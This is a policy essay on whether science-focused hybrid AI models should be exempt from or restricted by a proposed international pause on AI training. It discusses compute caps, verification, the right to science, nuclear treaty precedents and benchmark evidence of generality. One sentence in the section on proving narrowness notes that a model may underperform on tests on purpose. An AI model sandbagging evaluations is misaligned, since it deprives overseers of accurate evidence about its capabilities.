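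Much also depends on the cap. Aguirre would start at 10²⁷ FLOP, a thousand times higher than MIRI. His *Appendixes* count a base model's training towards the total for any model built on it, but Intern-S1 would still use less than 1 per cent of the cap. Below the cap, his rules depend on whether a model is strong in autonomy, generality or intelligence. He rates AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, as intelligent but not general, and its developer would need no permission to train it. The developer of a hybrid model that was both general and expert-level would only have to register it, and would need approval before training only if the model was also highly autonomous. So Aguirre supports precaution, but his scheme would not restrict most hybrid models by default.

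### A rule that rivals can check

In his talk, Scher says that countries will want to verify that everyone else is following the rules. Aguirre wants the limits on superintelligence to be hard and as unambiguous as possible. Scher and colleagues point to the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974, in which the United States and the Soviet Union capped their underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons. A numerical limit avoids arguments about what a vaguer rule means. Training computation can be capped in the same way, since inspectors can estimate it from the number of chips and how long they ran.

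Inspectors have no comparable way to measure a model's purpose. Scher gives the example of a former AI researcher who claims their startup now makes a product the treaty allows, and asks, "Is that actually true?" His proposed checks include interviews, whistleblowers and auditors inside companies, but he describes this part of the plan as a question mark. FAR.AI's summary of the talk also mentions that benign AI work is hard to distinguish from dangerous work.

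The same reasoning extends straightforwardly to hybrid models, although none of it is about them. Suppose American inspectors discover that a Chinese laboratory is using 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train an undeclared model on chemistry papers. If such models are presumed restricted, the run is a violation and has to stop, but if they are presumed exempt, the laboratory can keep training until the Americans prove that the model is general.

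Scher's 2026 paper argues that if high-risk organisations must register their research plans, forbidden work can go ahead only if officials misclassify it or somebody evades the process. An offender would then find it much harder to claim an honest mistake.

A presumption is no longer a simple rule once developers can rebut it. When a laboratory offers evidence that its model is narrow, the two governments have to make the kind of judgement that the rule was supposed to avoid. Supporters can reply that the governments would make this judgement before training began, and the run would not start unless they agreed. This keeps the treaty enforceable, but it also lets a government block a rival's medical research by never accepting the evidence.

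Verifiability is therefore a better argument for a flat cap with very few exceptions than for a presumption that developers can overturn. Aguirre similarly wants crisp definitions for the development that governments must prohibit, but strong institutions to manage the general AI systems that have "many gray areas". Most hybrid models seem to belong in the second group.

### Who holds the evidence

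The burden of proof should often fall on whoever has better access to the facts. Aguirre would require the developers of powerful AI to produce a safety case, a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe. The developer of a highly general, capable and autonomous system would by default be liable for any harm it caused, even if the developer was not at fault. The developer could return to ordinary liability by showing, among other options, that the system was narrow, with "a fixed and quite limited scope of tasks" for which it was specifically designed and trained. A government agency or an accredited auditor would have to approve the safety case.

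Of these proposals, this one comes closest to making developers prove their models are narrow. A developer that failed to prove this would face greater liability, not a ban on training, so applying the idea to a pause is again an inference. The MIRI draft applies the principle directly to training, though not to narrowness. It lets officials refuse a run above 10²² FLOP solely because the developer has not given them enough access to its data.

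The developer of a hybrid model knows how much of its training data is chemistry and how much is computer code, and can test the model at each stage of training. An inspector would find it hard to get this information. Scher's 2026 paper suggests a rule that would use it. Code could make up no more than 5 per cent of a model's training data, and the finished model would have to score below some limit on tests of AI research. A developer could easily check the share of code. But the rule is meant to stop AI from automating AI research, and a model could satisfy it without being narrow.

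Miles Brundage, who used to lead policy research at OpenAI, is more doubtful about how much developers can prove. In *Finding Ways to Credibly Signal the Benignness of AI Development and Deployment*, he calls it inherently difficult to show credibly that AI work is benign, because AI has so many possible uses and the evidence may compromise security, privacy or intellectual property. For example, a drug company might reasonably refuse to show its unpublished compounds to inspectors from two governments.

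To protect such secrets, the MIRI draft requires that officials view the data under supervision, that a log record who has seen what, and that inspectors take none of it away. Scher also suggests automated code reviews that would report only possible violations. These measures would help with confidentiality if both sides trusted the software.

They would not help a developer that lacks the evidence itself, which is often true of teams that adapt someone else's model. The Intern-S1 team knew far more than an inspector about what it had added to Qwen3, but not necessarily much more about Qwen3 itself. Testing the finished model would not fully make up for the missing evidence since, according to Scher, it is currently infeasible to establish an upper limit on what an AI system can do.

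If neither side can obtain the evidence, putting the burden of proof on the developer only means that nobody trains the model. People who are mainly worried about irreversible mistakes would accept that result, but they would be relying on that worry, not on the argument that the developer has better information.

### The "born secret" rule

The United States has restricted a whole category of knowledge by default before. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 defined "restricted data" as all data about making or using atomic weapons, producing fissionable material, or using that material to generate power, except data that the new Atomic Energy Commission decided could be published without harming national security. Such data is called "born secret" because it was secret as soon as anyone thought of it, even a private citizen with no government connection, without an official having to classify it.

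The rule works like a presumption of restriction for hybrid models, because the restriction stands if officials do nothing. Scher and colleagues cite it as a precedent for their limits on AI research, but they don't apply it to scientific models. The comparison is also imperfect, because the 1946 Act defined its category by subject, while a hybrid model may raise concern only because of its general abilities, even if its subject is harmless.

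In his talk, Scher calls the doctrine relatively extreme and controversial, and its legality is still unclear. In 1979 the government sued to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. The magazine argued that the ban violated its freedom of speech. The government dropped the case after similar information appeared elsewhere, so the Supreme Court never ruled on the question. Scher and colleagues say that precedents like this show that a measure is feasible but don't show that it will work.

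The 1946 definition also covered nuclear power, a peaceful use the country wanted to develop. The Commission could have released the relevant data piece by piece, but a civilian nuclear industry needed broader access. Congress passed a second Atomic Energy Act in 1954, partly so that private companies could use some of the restricted data.

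## The case for presuming these models exempt

The groups most likely to want this default have mostly argued about other rules. Drug companies have tried to keep the EU AI Act from applying to medicines research, and lawyers at one research institute have suggested exemptions from California's planned rules for frontier AI. Neither group was discussing a pause, so this case is also a reconstruction.

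The case for presuming exemption starts from the purpose of a pause. If governments want to stop the growth of general capability, a model built for chemistry is outside their target until somebody shows otherwise. Governments that limit research should also have to justify the limits. States and scientists are more likely to join a pause, and to obey it, if they can see what they gain. Small laboratories cannot afford to prove that a model lacks general abilities, so a presumption of restriction would leave the field to large firms.

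### A chemistry model is not the target

Scher and colleagues already encourage application-specific research in their Article VIII, and they cap computation only because they cannot measure capability in advance. A defender of exemption would say that officials should disregard computation as a measure of capability when they have good reason to think it is misleading. Staff of the Institute for Law & AI make a related point in *LawAI's comments on the Draft Report* (Weil, Arnold and colleagues, 2025), which responds to a report requested by California's governor. They consider training computation a good indicator of advanced capabilities but acknowledge some exceptions among specialised models. A model trained on protein structures with 10²⁴ FLOP may become very good at working with them without gaining broader capabilities.

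The European drug industry also bases its argument on what AI tools are used for. Its trade federation, EFPIA, maintains that tools used solely for medicines research are exempt from the AI Act, and that existing law already governs the safety of medicines. EFPIA seems not entirely sure of the first point, since its *AI Across the Medicines Lifecycle* asks regulators to clarify how far the research exemption extends. Slawther (2026), in *EU AI Act Could ‘Set Back’ Benefits Of AI In Drug Development*, reports that some in the industry still fear the Act could reach further than necessary.

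This premise is doubtful because a developer's purpose does not limit what a model learns. Chemistry papers contain arguments, statistics and instructions as well as facts about molecules, and a model that learns to predict their text gains some skill at all of these. Intern-S1's developers built it for science but also advertised its general reasoning. Medicines law would not address this problem either, because a drug regulator checks whether a compound is safe and effective and has no reason to test whether the model that proposed it can also write malware.

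The defender can reply that a scientific purpose is only a reason to start from exemption. Officials could still end the exemption by pointing to the training data, the base model or the developer's own claims, and the developer's claim about Intern-S1's reasoning might be enough by itself. They could also monitor the model during training. The MIRI draft lets them request checkpoints (saved copies of a partly trained model), so they could test a model they had doubts about before anyone released it.

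This reply works fairly well for a model trained from scratch on proteins and captions, because any general ability would have to appear during a run that officials can observe. It works less well for a model built on a powerful general model, because someone defending the exemption has to argue that the new training adds little.

### The right to science

Article 15 of the International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights, a United Nations treaty of 1966, recognises everyone's right to enjoy the benefits of scientific progress and obliges states to respect the freedom that scientific research needs. *General comment No. 25* (2020), from the UN Committee on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights, allows states to limit these rights only if the limit has a basis in law, promotes the general welfare and is proportionate to its aim. If several measures would achieve the aim, the state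 must choose the least restrictive. Any limit on the content of research carries "a strict burden of justification by States".

Under this standard, a government that wanted to forbid a hybrid protein model would have to explain why a milder measure, such as inspecting the training run, would not be enough. If it had no evidence about the model, it could not do so, and the laboratory could go ahead.

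Weil and colleagues similarly suggest that open-source models might be "generally exempt" until somebody shows that they materially increase a specific kind of risk, that milder restrictions would not adequately limit that risk, and that the proposed restriction is narrowly tailored. Their suggestion concerns Californian regulation, but it could apply almost unchanged to hybrid models.

In *LFF's Statement to the European Medicines Agency regarding Annex 22*, the life-sciences consortium LifeFactFuture objected to draft European rules on AI in drug manufacturing. It opposed blanket bans and favoured case-by-case evaluation, a weaker request than exemption by default. Case-by-case evaluation would help a developer with good evidence, but it would not settle cases with too little evidence to decide.

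The Committee's own example of a badly justified restriction is international drug control. The drug treaties classify some substances as harmful and without medical value, which impairs research on them. The Committee found that some of these classifications had too little scientific support, and it mentions credible evidence that cannabis can treat certain epilepsies. A presumption that hybrid models are restricted could similarly persist because it prevents the research that might show it to be mistaken. Nobody could train a large hybrid model to find out how general it becomes.

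This premise has legal limits. The Committee's general comments carry weight but do not bind states. The United States signed the Covenant in 1977 but never ratified it, while China ratified it in 2001, so the treaty binds only one of the two governments that would lead MIRI's coalition.

A training cap also may not limit the content of research. Chemists could still study any molecule and would lose only one tool for doing so. The Committee mentions limits on the research process separately and does not attach the strict burden to them. A defender could answer that the Committee counts the choice of methods as part of scientific freedom, and that the least-restrictive test applies to every limit on the right.

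A pause advocate might also quote the Committee's support for the precautionary principle, which it applies to harm that threatens human life or is serious and effectively irreversible. The harm feared from superintelligence fits both descriptions. But the Committee adds that precaution should not prevent scientific progress. It regards the principle as more controversial when states apply it to research than to the uses of research, and it recommends informed public deliberation in controversial cases. Training a model is hard to classify as either, since a finished model is both a result of research and a tool that people can use immediately.

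The hardest objection for defenders of presumed exemption is that a government might meet its burden of justification just once, for all hybrid models. It could argue in its legislature that these models are too risky to allow without proof, and then require each laboratory to prove that its own model deserves an exception.

The defender's best answer is that the government must then justify the default itself. It would have to show, and keep showing, that exempting hybrid models under inspection would fail to protect the public. The Committee applies a strong presumption against measures that reverse progress on the right to science, including legal changes that reduce international collaboration. States may keep such measures only as long as they are necessary, so a pause that could last for decades would need regular reviews. Human rights law does not require either default, but it makes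 a presumption of restriction considerably harder to adopt without evidence.

### The nuclear bargain

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons, signed in 1968, is the best-known precedent for persuading states to give up a dangerous technology by offering them its benefits. Under Article II, states without nuclear weapons agree not to acquire them. Article IV, in the text published by UNODA, recognises an "inalienable right" to research, produce and use nuclear energy for peaceful purposes. It also commits every party to facilitate the fullest possible exchange of equipment, materials and information. Cleary's *Persuading Countries to Forgo Nuclear Fuel-Making* describes the usual reading of the treaty as a "fundamental bargain", in which the nuclear powers share peaceful technology and move towards disarmament, and the others forgo weapons.

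A pause would require a similar sacrifice from countries that have never trained a frontier model. Scher and colleagues recognize this and offer members security, access to AI infrastructure and continued use of AI chips under supervision. Most of these benefits concern running existing models. A government that wanted its universities to build a model for tropical diseases or local crops might not be satisfied with continued access to an American chatbot. The UN committee makes a related complaint that advising poor states to focus only on applied science widens the gap in knowledge and power between states. Exempting hybrid models would let such countries develop new models.

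But the nuclear treaty is a poor precedent for leaving scientific models alone, because it came with inspections. Article III requires non-nuclear-weapon states to accept safeguards on all nuclear material in all their peaceful activities, even if nobody suspects them of anything. The right in Article IV also applies only to conduct that complies with Articles I and II, as the conference statement in New Paradigms Forum's *NPT Article IV* emphasises.

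The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty is a better precedent for allowing scientific models under observation than for restricting them. Under Article III, safeguards should avoid hampering economic or technological development. Presuming these models exempt is compatible with this arrangement because inspectors could still look for evidence of general capability. A laboratory could declare its training run, open its data to inspectors and continue unless they found such evidence.

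Political scientists disagree about whether the bargain worked. *Spreading Temptation* (Fuhrmann, 2009) found that peaceful nuclear assistance makes weapons more likely to spread, even when it consists of training scientists or supplying research reactors. *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (Miller, 2017) found that states with nuclear energy programmes are no more likely than others to seek or acquire weapons. Miller argues that this is because the programmes attract monitoring that can detect weapons work, and because states that depend on nuclear trade have more to lose from sanctions.

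Miller's result depends partly on how "energy programme" is defined. If it means having a power reactor in operation or under construction, countries with an energy programme are more than twice as likely as others to start a weapons programme in a given year, according to CleanTechnica's *Self-Styled “Pro-Nuclear Environmentalists” In Denial About Connections Between Nuclear Power & Weapons*, an article critical of nuclear power.

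If Miller is right, exempt laboratories might make a pause easier to enforce, because they would have declared sites and something to lose. However, his first reason assumes that inspectors can recognise weapons work. Nuclear inspectors can measure how far a country has enriched its uranium, but AI inspectors have no equally good way to measure how general a model is.

Even with that measurement, states have argued about the bargain for decades. In *The Priorities for 2026 NPT Review Conference (4)* (April 2026), Iran's Permanent Mission in Vienna claimed that the right in Article IV includes a full national fuel cycle, and that safeguards must not affect it. A full fuel cycle includes enrichment, which can produce either reactor fuel or material for a bomb. The conference ended in May without an agreed outcome, the third in a row to do so. Flatoff and Kimball, in *2026 NPT Review Conference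 Stymied by Disputes* (2026), report that language about Iran was a very important reason, and that Iran wanted the text to condemn American and Israeli attacks on its safeguarded facilities. Governments that exempted hybrid models should expect similar arguments about what counts as science.

Article V of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty may offer the closest parallel to hybrid models, and it supports restricting them. In the 1960s, engineers hoped to use nuclear explosions to dig canals and harbours. Nobody could build an explosive that would move earth but be useless as a weapon, so the treaty forbade non-nuclear states to have any such device. In return, Article V promised them the benefits of peaceful explosions at low cost, and the nuclear powers would supply the devices. A pause could copy this by letting a few supervised laboratories train hybrid models and share the results with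 everyone else.

The precedent is not encouraging for the countries that would have to wait. No state ever received a peaceful explosion under Article V, largely because the idea proved impractical. Governments asked to accept a similar promise about AI might prefer a right to build their own models.

### What proof would cost a small laboratory

Developers would need about the same effort to prove that a model is narrow whether the training run was large or small. They would have to test the model on many unrelated subjects, keep records of the training data and provide people to answer the inspectors' questions. A large firm can spread this work over many models, but a university group may train only one every few years.

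Figures from Scher and colleagues indicate how small the affected runs could be. They calculate that 16 H100s, a type of Nvidia AI chip, would take 7.3 days to reach 10²² FLOP, under assumptions that they call optimistic. That is about 2,800 chip-hours. At an illustrative rental price of $2.50 per chip-hour, the limits in their draft correspond to these costs:

| Size of run | Treatment in the MIRI draft | Approximate computing cost |
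|---|---|---|
| 10²² FLOP | approval needed above this | $7,000 |
| 10²³ FLOP | ban on further training of older models above this | $70,000 |
| 10²⁴ FLOP | ban on all training above this | $700,000 |

Real runs use chips less efficiently and might cost two or three times as much. Even so, a laboratory could need American and Chinese approval for a run that cost less than one piece of laboratory equipment, and it could easily spend more on proving that the model was narrow than on training it.

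Large firms would also benefit because they already own general models trained before the pause. They could keep selling these to chemists while a university waited for permission to train a specialised alternative.

Weil and colleagues list small businesses, and startups in fragile funding environments, among the groups that lawmakers might exempt from AI rules, though they don't claim that such groups should always be exempt. They also argue that the special challenges of the most advanced models come from the models themselves and not from who created them. This counts against exempting such groups from a training pause, because a general model would be just as dangerous if a university trained it.

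The cost of proof is therefore a better reason to lower that cost than to stop requiring proof. Weil and colleagues suggest tiered rules, under which smaller developers might have to file reports but not carry out the same evaluations as large ones. A defender of exemption could accept this for laboratories that can produce some evidence, but not for teams that adapted someone else's model and have no such evidence.

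Exemptions also matter most above the computation cap, where the danger is greatest and few small laboratories can afford to work. At the same rental price, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP would cost about $70 million. If governments presumed hybrid models exempt at every size, the exemptions above the cap would mainly benefit the large firms that the pause is supposed to restrain.

A defender of the presumption could give it up above the cap and keep it below, where it would spare small teams from proving that their models are narrow. Evo 2 and ESM3 are above the cap, but neither uses language, so governments could exempt genome and protein models as a class. It would be harder to compromise on the post-training limit. The limit is $70,000, which a university could easily afford, but some models that scientists would want to adapt are already far above the cap.

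## Whether a model can be shown to be narrow or general

Evidence can overturn either default, but it is much easier to show that a hybrid model is general than that it is narrow. An inspector can show that it is general by finding enough unrelated tasks that it does well. A developer who wants to show that it is narrow has to rule out good performance on every task outside its field, including tasks nobody has thought to test.

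### Why narrowness is harder to prove

Suppose a chemistry model fails tests on 57 subjects that a tester picked at random from a long list. If the model were in fact competent in a fraction p of the subjects on the list, its chance of failing all 57 would be

(1 − p)⁵⁷

which is still 5 per cent when p is about 0.05. The tester could therefore be fairly confident only that the model is competent in no more than about one subject in twenty. On a list of 1,000 subjects, that leaves room for about 50. Nobody has a complete list of what an AI model might do, so the real uncertainty is larger.

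The calculation also assumes that every failure shows a missing ability. A model may have the ability but handle the format of the question badly, in which case better prompts or a little more training may raise its score. A model may also underperform on purpose, or its developer may make it do so. A low score is therefore much weaker evidence of narrowness than a high score is of generality.

High scores can mislead too, because a model may have seen the test questions during training. Testers can fix this fairly easily by writing new questions, but they have no equally simple fix for a misleadingly low score.

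Wang, Selbst and colleagues note that tests of broad abilities such as reasoning usually consist of multiple-choice or yes-or-no questions, and that the scores often have little connection with performance on real tasks. This limits what the tests can show about any hybrid model that accepts free text, even one its developers meant only for chemistry.

Before training, officials can examine the planned data, the computation, the type of output and the base model. During training, they can test checkpoints. The best evidence comes from testing the finished model, which they can do only after training.

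### Data and computation

One possible test is the share of ordinary language in the training data. A model trained only on molecular data is unlikely to learn to argue or write code, and inspectors can check the data before the training run starts. But the share depends heavily on how developers format and count the data.

In *TxGemma*, Wang, Schmidgall and colleagues (2025) report that each of the model's drug-development examples contains an English instruction, two or three sentences of biochemical background and a question. The answer may be a single letter. Officials who classified models by their share of language would call the prediction version of TxGemma largely a language model, although its training made it much less general than its base model.

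Developers can also turn scientific data into language, so the same fact about a compound would count as one or the other depending on whether it appears in a table or a sentence. *Intern-S1-Pro* (2026), a paper on a trillion-parameter successor to Intern-S1, describes how the Shanghai AI Laboratory used templates to turn tables from PubChem, a chemistry database, into grammatical prose. The laboratory also wrote dozens of differently worded instructions for the same concept.

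Counting in tokens creates a further problem. Intern-S1 splits molecular formulas into tokens more efficiently than other models do, fitting up to 70 per cent more characters into each one. Suppose half the tokens in a dataset represent molecules. If a developer switched to a tokeniser that was 70 per cent more efficient on molecules, their share would fall to

(50 / 1.7) / (50 / 1.7 + 50) ≈ 37 per cent

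without any change in the data.

The label "scientific" can also be broad. *Intern-S1* counts mathematics as one of its six scientific domains, and mathematical training may well improve general reasoning. A test based on training data could therefore pass a general reasoner trained mostly on mathematics. When the team filtered web pages for science, manual checks found that the share on the target subject rose from about 2 per cent to 50 per cent, so about half of a corpus filtered this way could still be on other subjects.

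Planned computation is even less informative. Google trained the prediction and conversation versions of TxGemma on the same number of tokens with the same set-up of chips. For the largest size, this comes to

6 × (27 × 10⁹) × (67 × 10⁹) ≈ 1.1 × 10²² FLOP

which is just above the level at which the MIRI draft requires approval. An official would have seen two identical numbers, but the finished versions were 20 percentage points apart on a test of general knowledge. The difference came from the data. The prediction version trained only on therapeutic examples, whereas 70 per cent of the conversation version's data consisted of general instructions and answers.

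A larger run can even leave a model with fewer general abilities. *Training a Scientific Reasoning Model for Chemistry* (Narayanan, Bou and colleagues, 2025) describes ether0, which the research organisation FutureHouse built from Mistral-Small-24B, a general language model. FutureHouse used reinforcement learning, in which a model tries problems and is rewarded for correct answers. This training made ether0 worse at general conversation, even though the final phase ran on 384 H100 chips for four days. At the rate Scher and colleagues assume for these chips, that is about 1.3 × 10²³ FLOP, slightly over their cap on further training of older models. The true figure is probably lower, because reinforcement learning tends to use chips inefficiently.

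Developers can forecast some results accurately. The Intern-S1 team predicted a final training loss (a measure of how badly a model predicts the next token) of about 1.16, and the actual loss was between 1.17 and 1.18. But loss is an average over all the data, so an inspector cannot learn from the forecast which abilities will improve.

General instruction data is probably the most useful thing to look for before training, since adding it preserved TxGemma's general abilities. A large amount of it should make officials doubt a claim that a model will be narrow, though its absence would not prove the claim.

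### The type of output

Officials could also classify a model by what it can output, as the European Commission's language criterion does. This works well in extreme cases. *A Framework for General-Purpose AI Model Categorisation* (Burden, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that can output only a single bit, which could hardly show logical reasoning except by answering multiple-choice questions.

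A test based on the form of a model's output would class some hybrid models as narrow even though they contain a good deal of knowledge about unrelated subjects. TxGemma's prediction version, for example, learned to answer with a letter, a number or a molecule, but a letter is enough to answer multiple-choice questions about law or history.

Officials should judge a model by what it can output rather than by what its developers trained it to output. ProteinDT cannot write words, but ether0 kept Mistral's entire vocabulary and gained four tokens that mark where its reasoning and its answer begin and end. It reasons in English before answering with a molecule or reaction, so officials who looked only at its answers would wrongly put it in the same class as ProteinDT.

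The test also mistakes some narrow models for general ones, so officials would still have to make exceptions for models such as speech transcribers, whose words come directly from the input.

### The base model

Training a model from scratch supports a developer's claim that it is narrow only if the training data contains little ordinary language, because developers also train general models from scratch. Starting from a general base model is stronger evidence that the model is general, because it shows that the model began with general abilities. Officials can easily check whether a developer used such a base model if the developer is honest about where the parameters came from.

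A rule based only on the base model would class TxGemma's prediction version, ether0 and Intern-S1 all as general, even though later training affected them very differently. The rule would also be awkward to apply to ProteinDT, whose text component started as a small language model trained only on scientific papers.

A model can also gain general ability from training data produced by a general model, even if it wasn't built on one. FutureHouse began by training ether0 on 14,021 worked examples derived from the output of DeepSeek-R1, a general reasoning model. Google's Gemini then reworded some of the chemistry problems. The Shanghai AI Laboratory used another general model to caption scientific figures for training Intern-S1-Pro. A developer could do the same with a model trained from scratch, so officials should ask which models produced the training data as well as which model, if any,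 the developer built on.

### What checkpoints can reveal

Inspectors could test checkpoints during training to catch general abilities as they appear. Developers already monitor their runs in similar ways. For example, FutureHouse counted how often ether0's written reasoning showed four behaviors, including backtracking and checking its own work. These behaviors became more common when the model had to propose molecules with particular chemical groups, but changed little when it had to complete a partial molecule. An inspector could look for the same behaviors on problems unrelated to chemistry.

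An individual checkpoint may still give a poor idea of the finished model. To build ether0, FutureHouse first trained seven specialist models on different groups of tasks. It then trained a single model on 186,010 of their answers, and trained that model further on all the tasks together. Any of the specialists would have looked narrower than ether0. On some tasks, performance dropped when FutureHouse combined the specialists and recovered in the final phase, so a low score partway through a run may be temporary.

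Intern-S1's developers averaged the parameters of several of the best checkpoints, so the released model did not exist at any point during the training run. Inspectors would have to test the averaged model before its release.

Testing checkpoints is therefore more useful for stopping a training run than for approving one, because strong general performance at any stage is a good reason to intervene, while weak performance may improve with further training.

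### General scores compared with the base model

Once a model exists, testers can compare its scores on general benchmarks with those of its base model. In the clearest published comparison, Google compared the 27-billion-parameter versions of TxGemma with Gemma 2 on MMLU, a benchmark of 14,079 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects.

| Model | Score on MMLU |
|---|---|
| Gemma 2 (base) | 75.38% |
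| TxGemma, conversation version | 73.87% |
| TxGemma, prediction version | 53.60% |

Each question has four options, so random guessing would score 25 per cent. The prediction version therefore kept

(53.60 − 25) / (75.38 − 25) ≈ 57 per cent

of its base's advantage over guessing, while the conversation version kept 97 per cent. Training on drug-development data alone removed a great deal of general ability, but the result was still far from a model that knew only about drugs.

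The testers counted whichever option a model rated most probable as its answer, instead of asking it to write one. This probably helped the prediction version, whose conversation gets worse when a prompt departs from the expected format. Someone who had only chatted with it could easily have underestimated how much knowledge it contained.

The same doubt applies to ether0. Narayanan and colleagues report that the chemistry training removed its ability to follow general instructions and to hold a conversation of more than one turn. This loss is more drastic than TxGemma's, but they list it as a limitation without giving general benchmark scores. If ether0 is like TxGemma's prediction version, it may retain much of Mistral's knowledge. It can also still learn from an example in the prompt, at least in chemistry. Its accuracy on multiple-choice questions improved when testers supplied an example,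 while the general models they compared it with mostly stayed level or got slightly worse.

Intern-S1 went the other way. Its developers published scores for two sizes of the model alongside the corresponding versions of Qwen3:

| Benchmark | Qwen3, 235 billion parameters | Intern-S1 | Qwen3, 8 billion parameters | Intern-S1-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (14 subjects) | 82.2 | 83.5 | 73.7 | 74.8 |
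| GPQA (graduate science) | 71.1 | 77.3 | 62.0 | 65.2 |
| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 81.5 | 86.0 | 67.3 | 80.0 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 85.0 | 86.7 | 85.0 | 81.2 |
| SmolInstruct (small molecules) | 28.7 | 51.0 | 17.6 | 32.2 |
| ChemBench (chemistry) | 75.8 | 83.4 | 61.1 | 76.5 |
| MatBench (properties of materials) | 52.1 | 75.0 | 45.2 | 61.6 |
| ProteinLMBench (proteins) | 59.8 | 63.1 | 59.1 | 63.1 |

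The developers class the first four benchmarks as general. The larger model outscored Qwen3 by an average of 3.4 points on these and 14 points on the four scientific ones. Most of the measured improvement was therefore scientific, but the model did not become narrower, since it did at least as well as its base on every benchmark in the table.

The general gain may be smaller than it looks. GPQA consists of questions in biology, physics and chemistry, so a higher score there is partly a scientific gain. AIME 2025 has only 30 problems, so a gain of 4.5 points is little more than one extra correct answer. But Intern-S1 also gained the ability to interpret images, which Qwen3 lacks and these benchmarks don't test. On a test of mathematics with pictures, Intern-S1 scored higher than every other model in its developers' comparison.

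The figures also do not show that scientific data improves general reasoning. The developers trained Intern-S1 on general text as well, then used reinforcement learning on more than 1,000 kinds of task, including logic puzzles, cryptography and board games. To find out what the scientific data contributed, an inspector would need to compare Intern-S1 with a second model trained without that data. The developers ran smaller experiments of this kind, adding one dataset at a time to see which scores rose, so they may have better evidence than they published.

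Comparing the smaller model with the larger one gives a rough idea of whether a small pilot run could predict the results of a large one. The smaller model's average general gain was 3.3 points, almost the same as the larger model's, but the individual scores moved differently. The smaller model gained nearly three times as much in mathematics and got worse at following instructions, while the larger one improved slightly at following them. A pilot run might show the overall direction of change but miss the particular ability that worries an inspector. This is only one pair of models, and they also had different image components.

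A rule based on the change from the base model would probably exempt TxGemma and might exempt Intern-S1. Exempting them makes sense if the aim is to stop new general capability, but it would be a mistake to call either model narrow. Developers could also use a series of small, exempt improvements to make a large one. Intern-S1-Pro started from Intern-S1, which started from Qwen3, and each step in such a series could be modest. Officials could prevent this by comparing every new model with the best base model that existed when the pause began, rather than with its immediate predecessor.

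### Measuring generality directly

The Joint Research Centre (2025), the European Commission's science service, has published six outside studies on how to assess general-purpose models under the AI Act. The study by Burden and colleagues deals most directly with generality. It presents their views, not the Commission's.

They start from a list of 14 cognitive abilities and select four as a minimum for a general-purpose model:

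- attention and search
- comprehension and expression
- learning and abstraction
- quantitative and logical reasoning

ADeLe is a set of more than 16,000 questions rated by how much of each ability they demand. To measure reasoning at level 3, for example, testers discard questions that demand more than level 3 of any other ability, so that a model doesn't fail a reasoning question because the vocabulary is difficult. The model's score for an ability is the level at which it answers half the questions correctly.

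Ideally, the levels would correspond to human performance, so that about one person in 1,000 could answer a question at level 3. Directly confirming that only one person in 100,000 can answer a question would require testing about 100,000 people, so the paper suggests estimating the highest levels from results on easier questions.

Testers then combine the four scores. Burden and colleagues consider several kinds of average, as well as a rule that a model must reach a threshold on at least three of the four abilities. Under the threshold rule, a small change in the number of abilities required could reclassify several of the 15 language models they examined. The type of average made little difference, because most of these models had fairly even abilities, but it could matter much more for a hybrid model. Suppose one scores 6 in reasoning, 5 in search, 4 in learning and 1 in comprehension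 and expression:

- The arithmetic mean is 4.0.
- The geometric mean is about 3.3.
- The harmonic mean, which penalises low scores most, is about 2.5.

With a threshold of 4.0, this model would count as general under the arithmetic mean or the three-out-of-four rule, but not under either of the other averages.

The threshold also mixes how broad a model is with how good it is. Burden and colleagues say that 4.0 seems to capture the models people intuitively consider general, and give OpenAI's GPT-4o as an example, although its average in their table is 3.90. GPT-3.5 Turbo, an earlier OpenAI model, scores 2.30. Few people would call it narrow, since it could discuss almost any subject, though not always well. It might be reasonable to allow a broad but mediocre model during a pause, but a score below the threshold is not evidence that a model is confined to one field.

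All 15 examples are general language models, so the study provides no evidence about how the method would classify a scientific one. The method would also need some changes before it could be used for a pause. The four selected abilities leave out planning, which is on the list of 14 and is one of the abilities pause advocates worry about most. The tests must also suit a model's inputs and outputs, which would be straightforward for ether0 but very difficult for a model that handles only DNA, because there is no established way to pose a logic problem in DNA.

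The Joint Research Centre's *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models* also includes a method for identifying the most advanced models. It condenses many benchmark scores into a few numbers that capture most of the differences between models. This would work best if different abilities improved together, but *Intern-S1* suggests that scientific ability often doesn't improve with the others. The leading open models had improved rapidly on popular general benchmarks, but their scores on three scientific ones had not risen. A combined number could therefore hide the gap between general and scientific ability, which is the difference that matters for a hybrid model.

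Another Joint Research Centre study, on when a modified model counts as a new one, is more relevant to adapted models. It proposes comparing the original and modified models' abilities or their answers to individual questions. It also considers indirect measures, such as the amount of computation or data used in the modification, but calls for experiments to check whether these correspond to changes in behaviour. The two versions of TxGemma suggest that computation is an unreliable measure, since equal amounts of it had very different effects. A large change in behaviour can also mean that a model has become less general, as happened with the prediction version, so the rules for a pause would need to account for the direction of the change as well as its size.

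### How easily general ability returns

A model that has lost its general abilities might regain them with a little more training. If so, a low score on general tests would offer little security, especially once anyone could download the parameters. Neither FutureHouse nor Google appears to have tested this. Google's conversation version shows that including general data from the start can prevent the loss, but not how much training it would take to reverse it.

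Some indirect evidence suggests that a model that has stopped following instructions might need little training to follow them again. The Intern-S1 team compared small models that started from a plain base model with others that started from one already tuned to follow instructions. After further training, the models that started from the tuned one were better only at coding. The team guesses that in other fields, this kind of tuning mostly activates abilities the base model already has. If so, retraining might only have to reactivate the ability to follow instructions.

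An inspector could measure this by retraining a copy of the model on general instructions with a fixed budget, such as 1 per cent of the tokens in the original run, which for TxGemma would be 670 million. The inspector would also need to give the same training to a similar model that had never learned any language, to tell how much of the copy's ability had returned and how much was new.

This test would identify models that are only superficially narrow, but it would probably class almost every model with a general base as general. That seems too strict when the base is already public, because an ether0 that regained all of Mistral's abilities would add nothing new. The frozen network in the Intern-S2-Preview experiment is an extreme case, because removing the scientific component would restore the general model without any retraining. A more useful test for adapted models would be whether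 the retrained copy outperforms its original base.

### What the tests can establish for each kind of model

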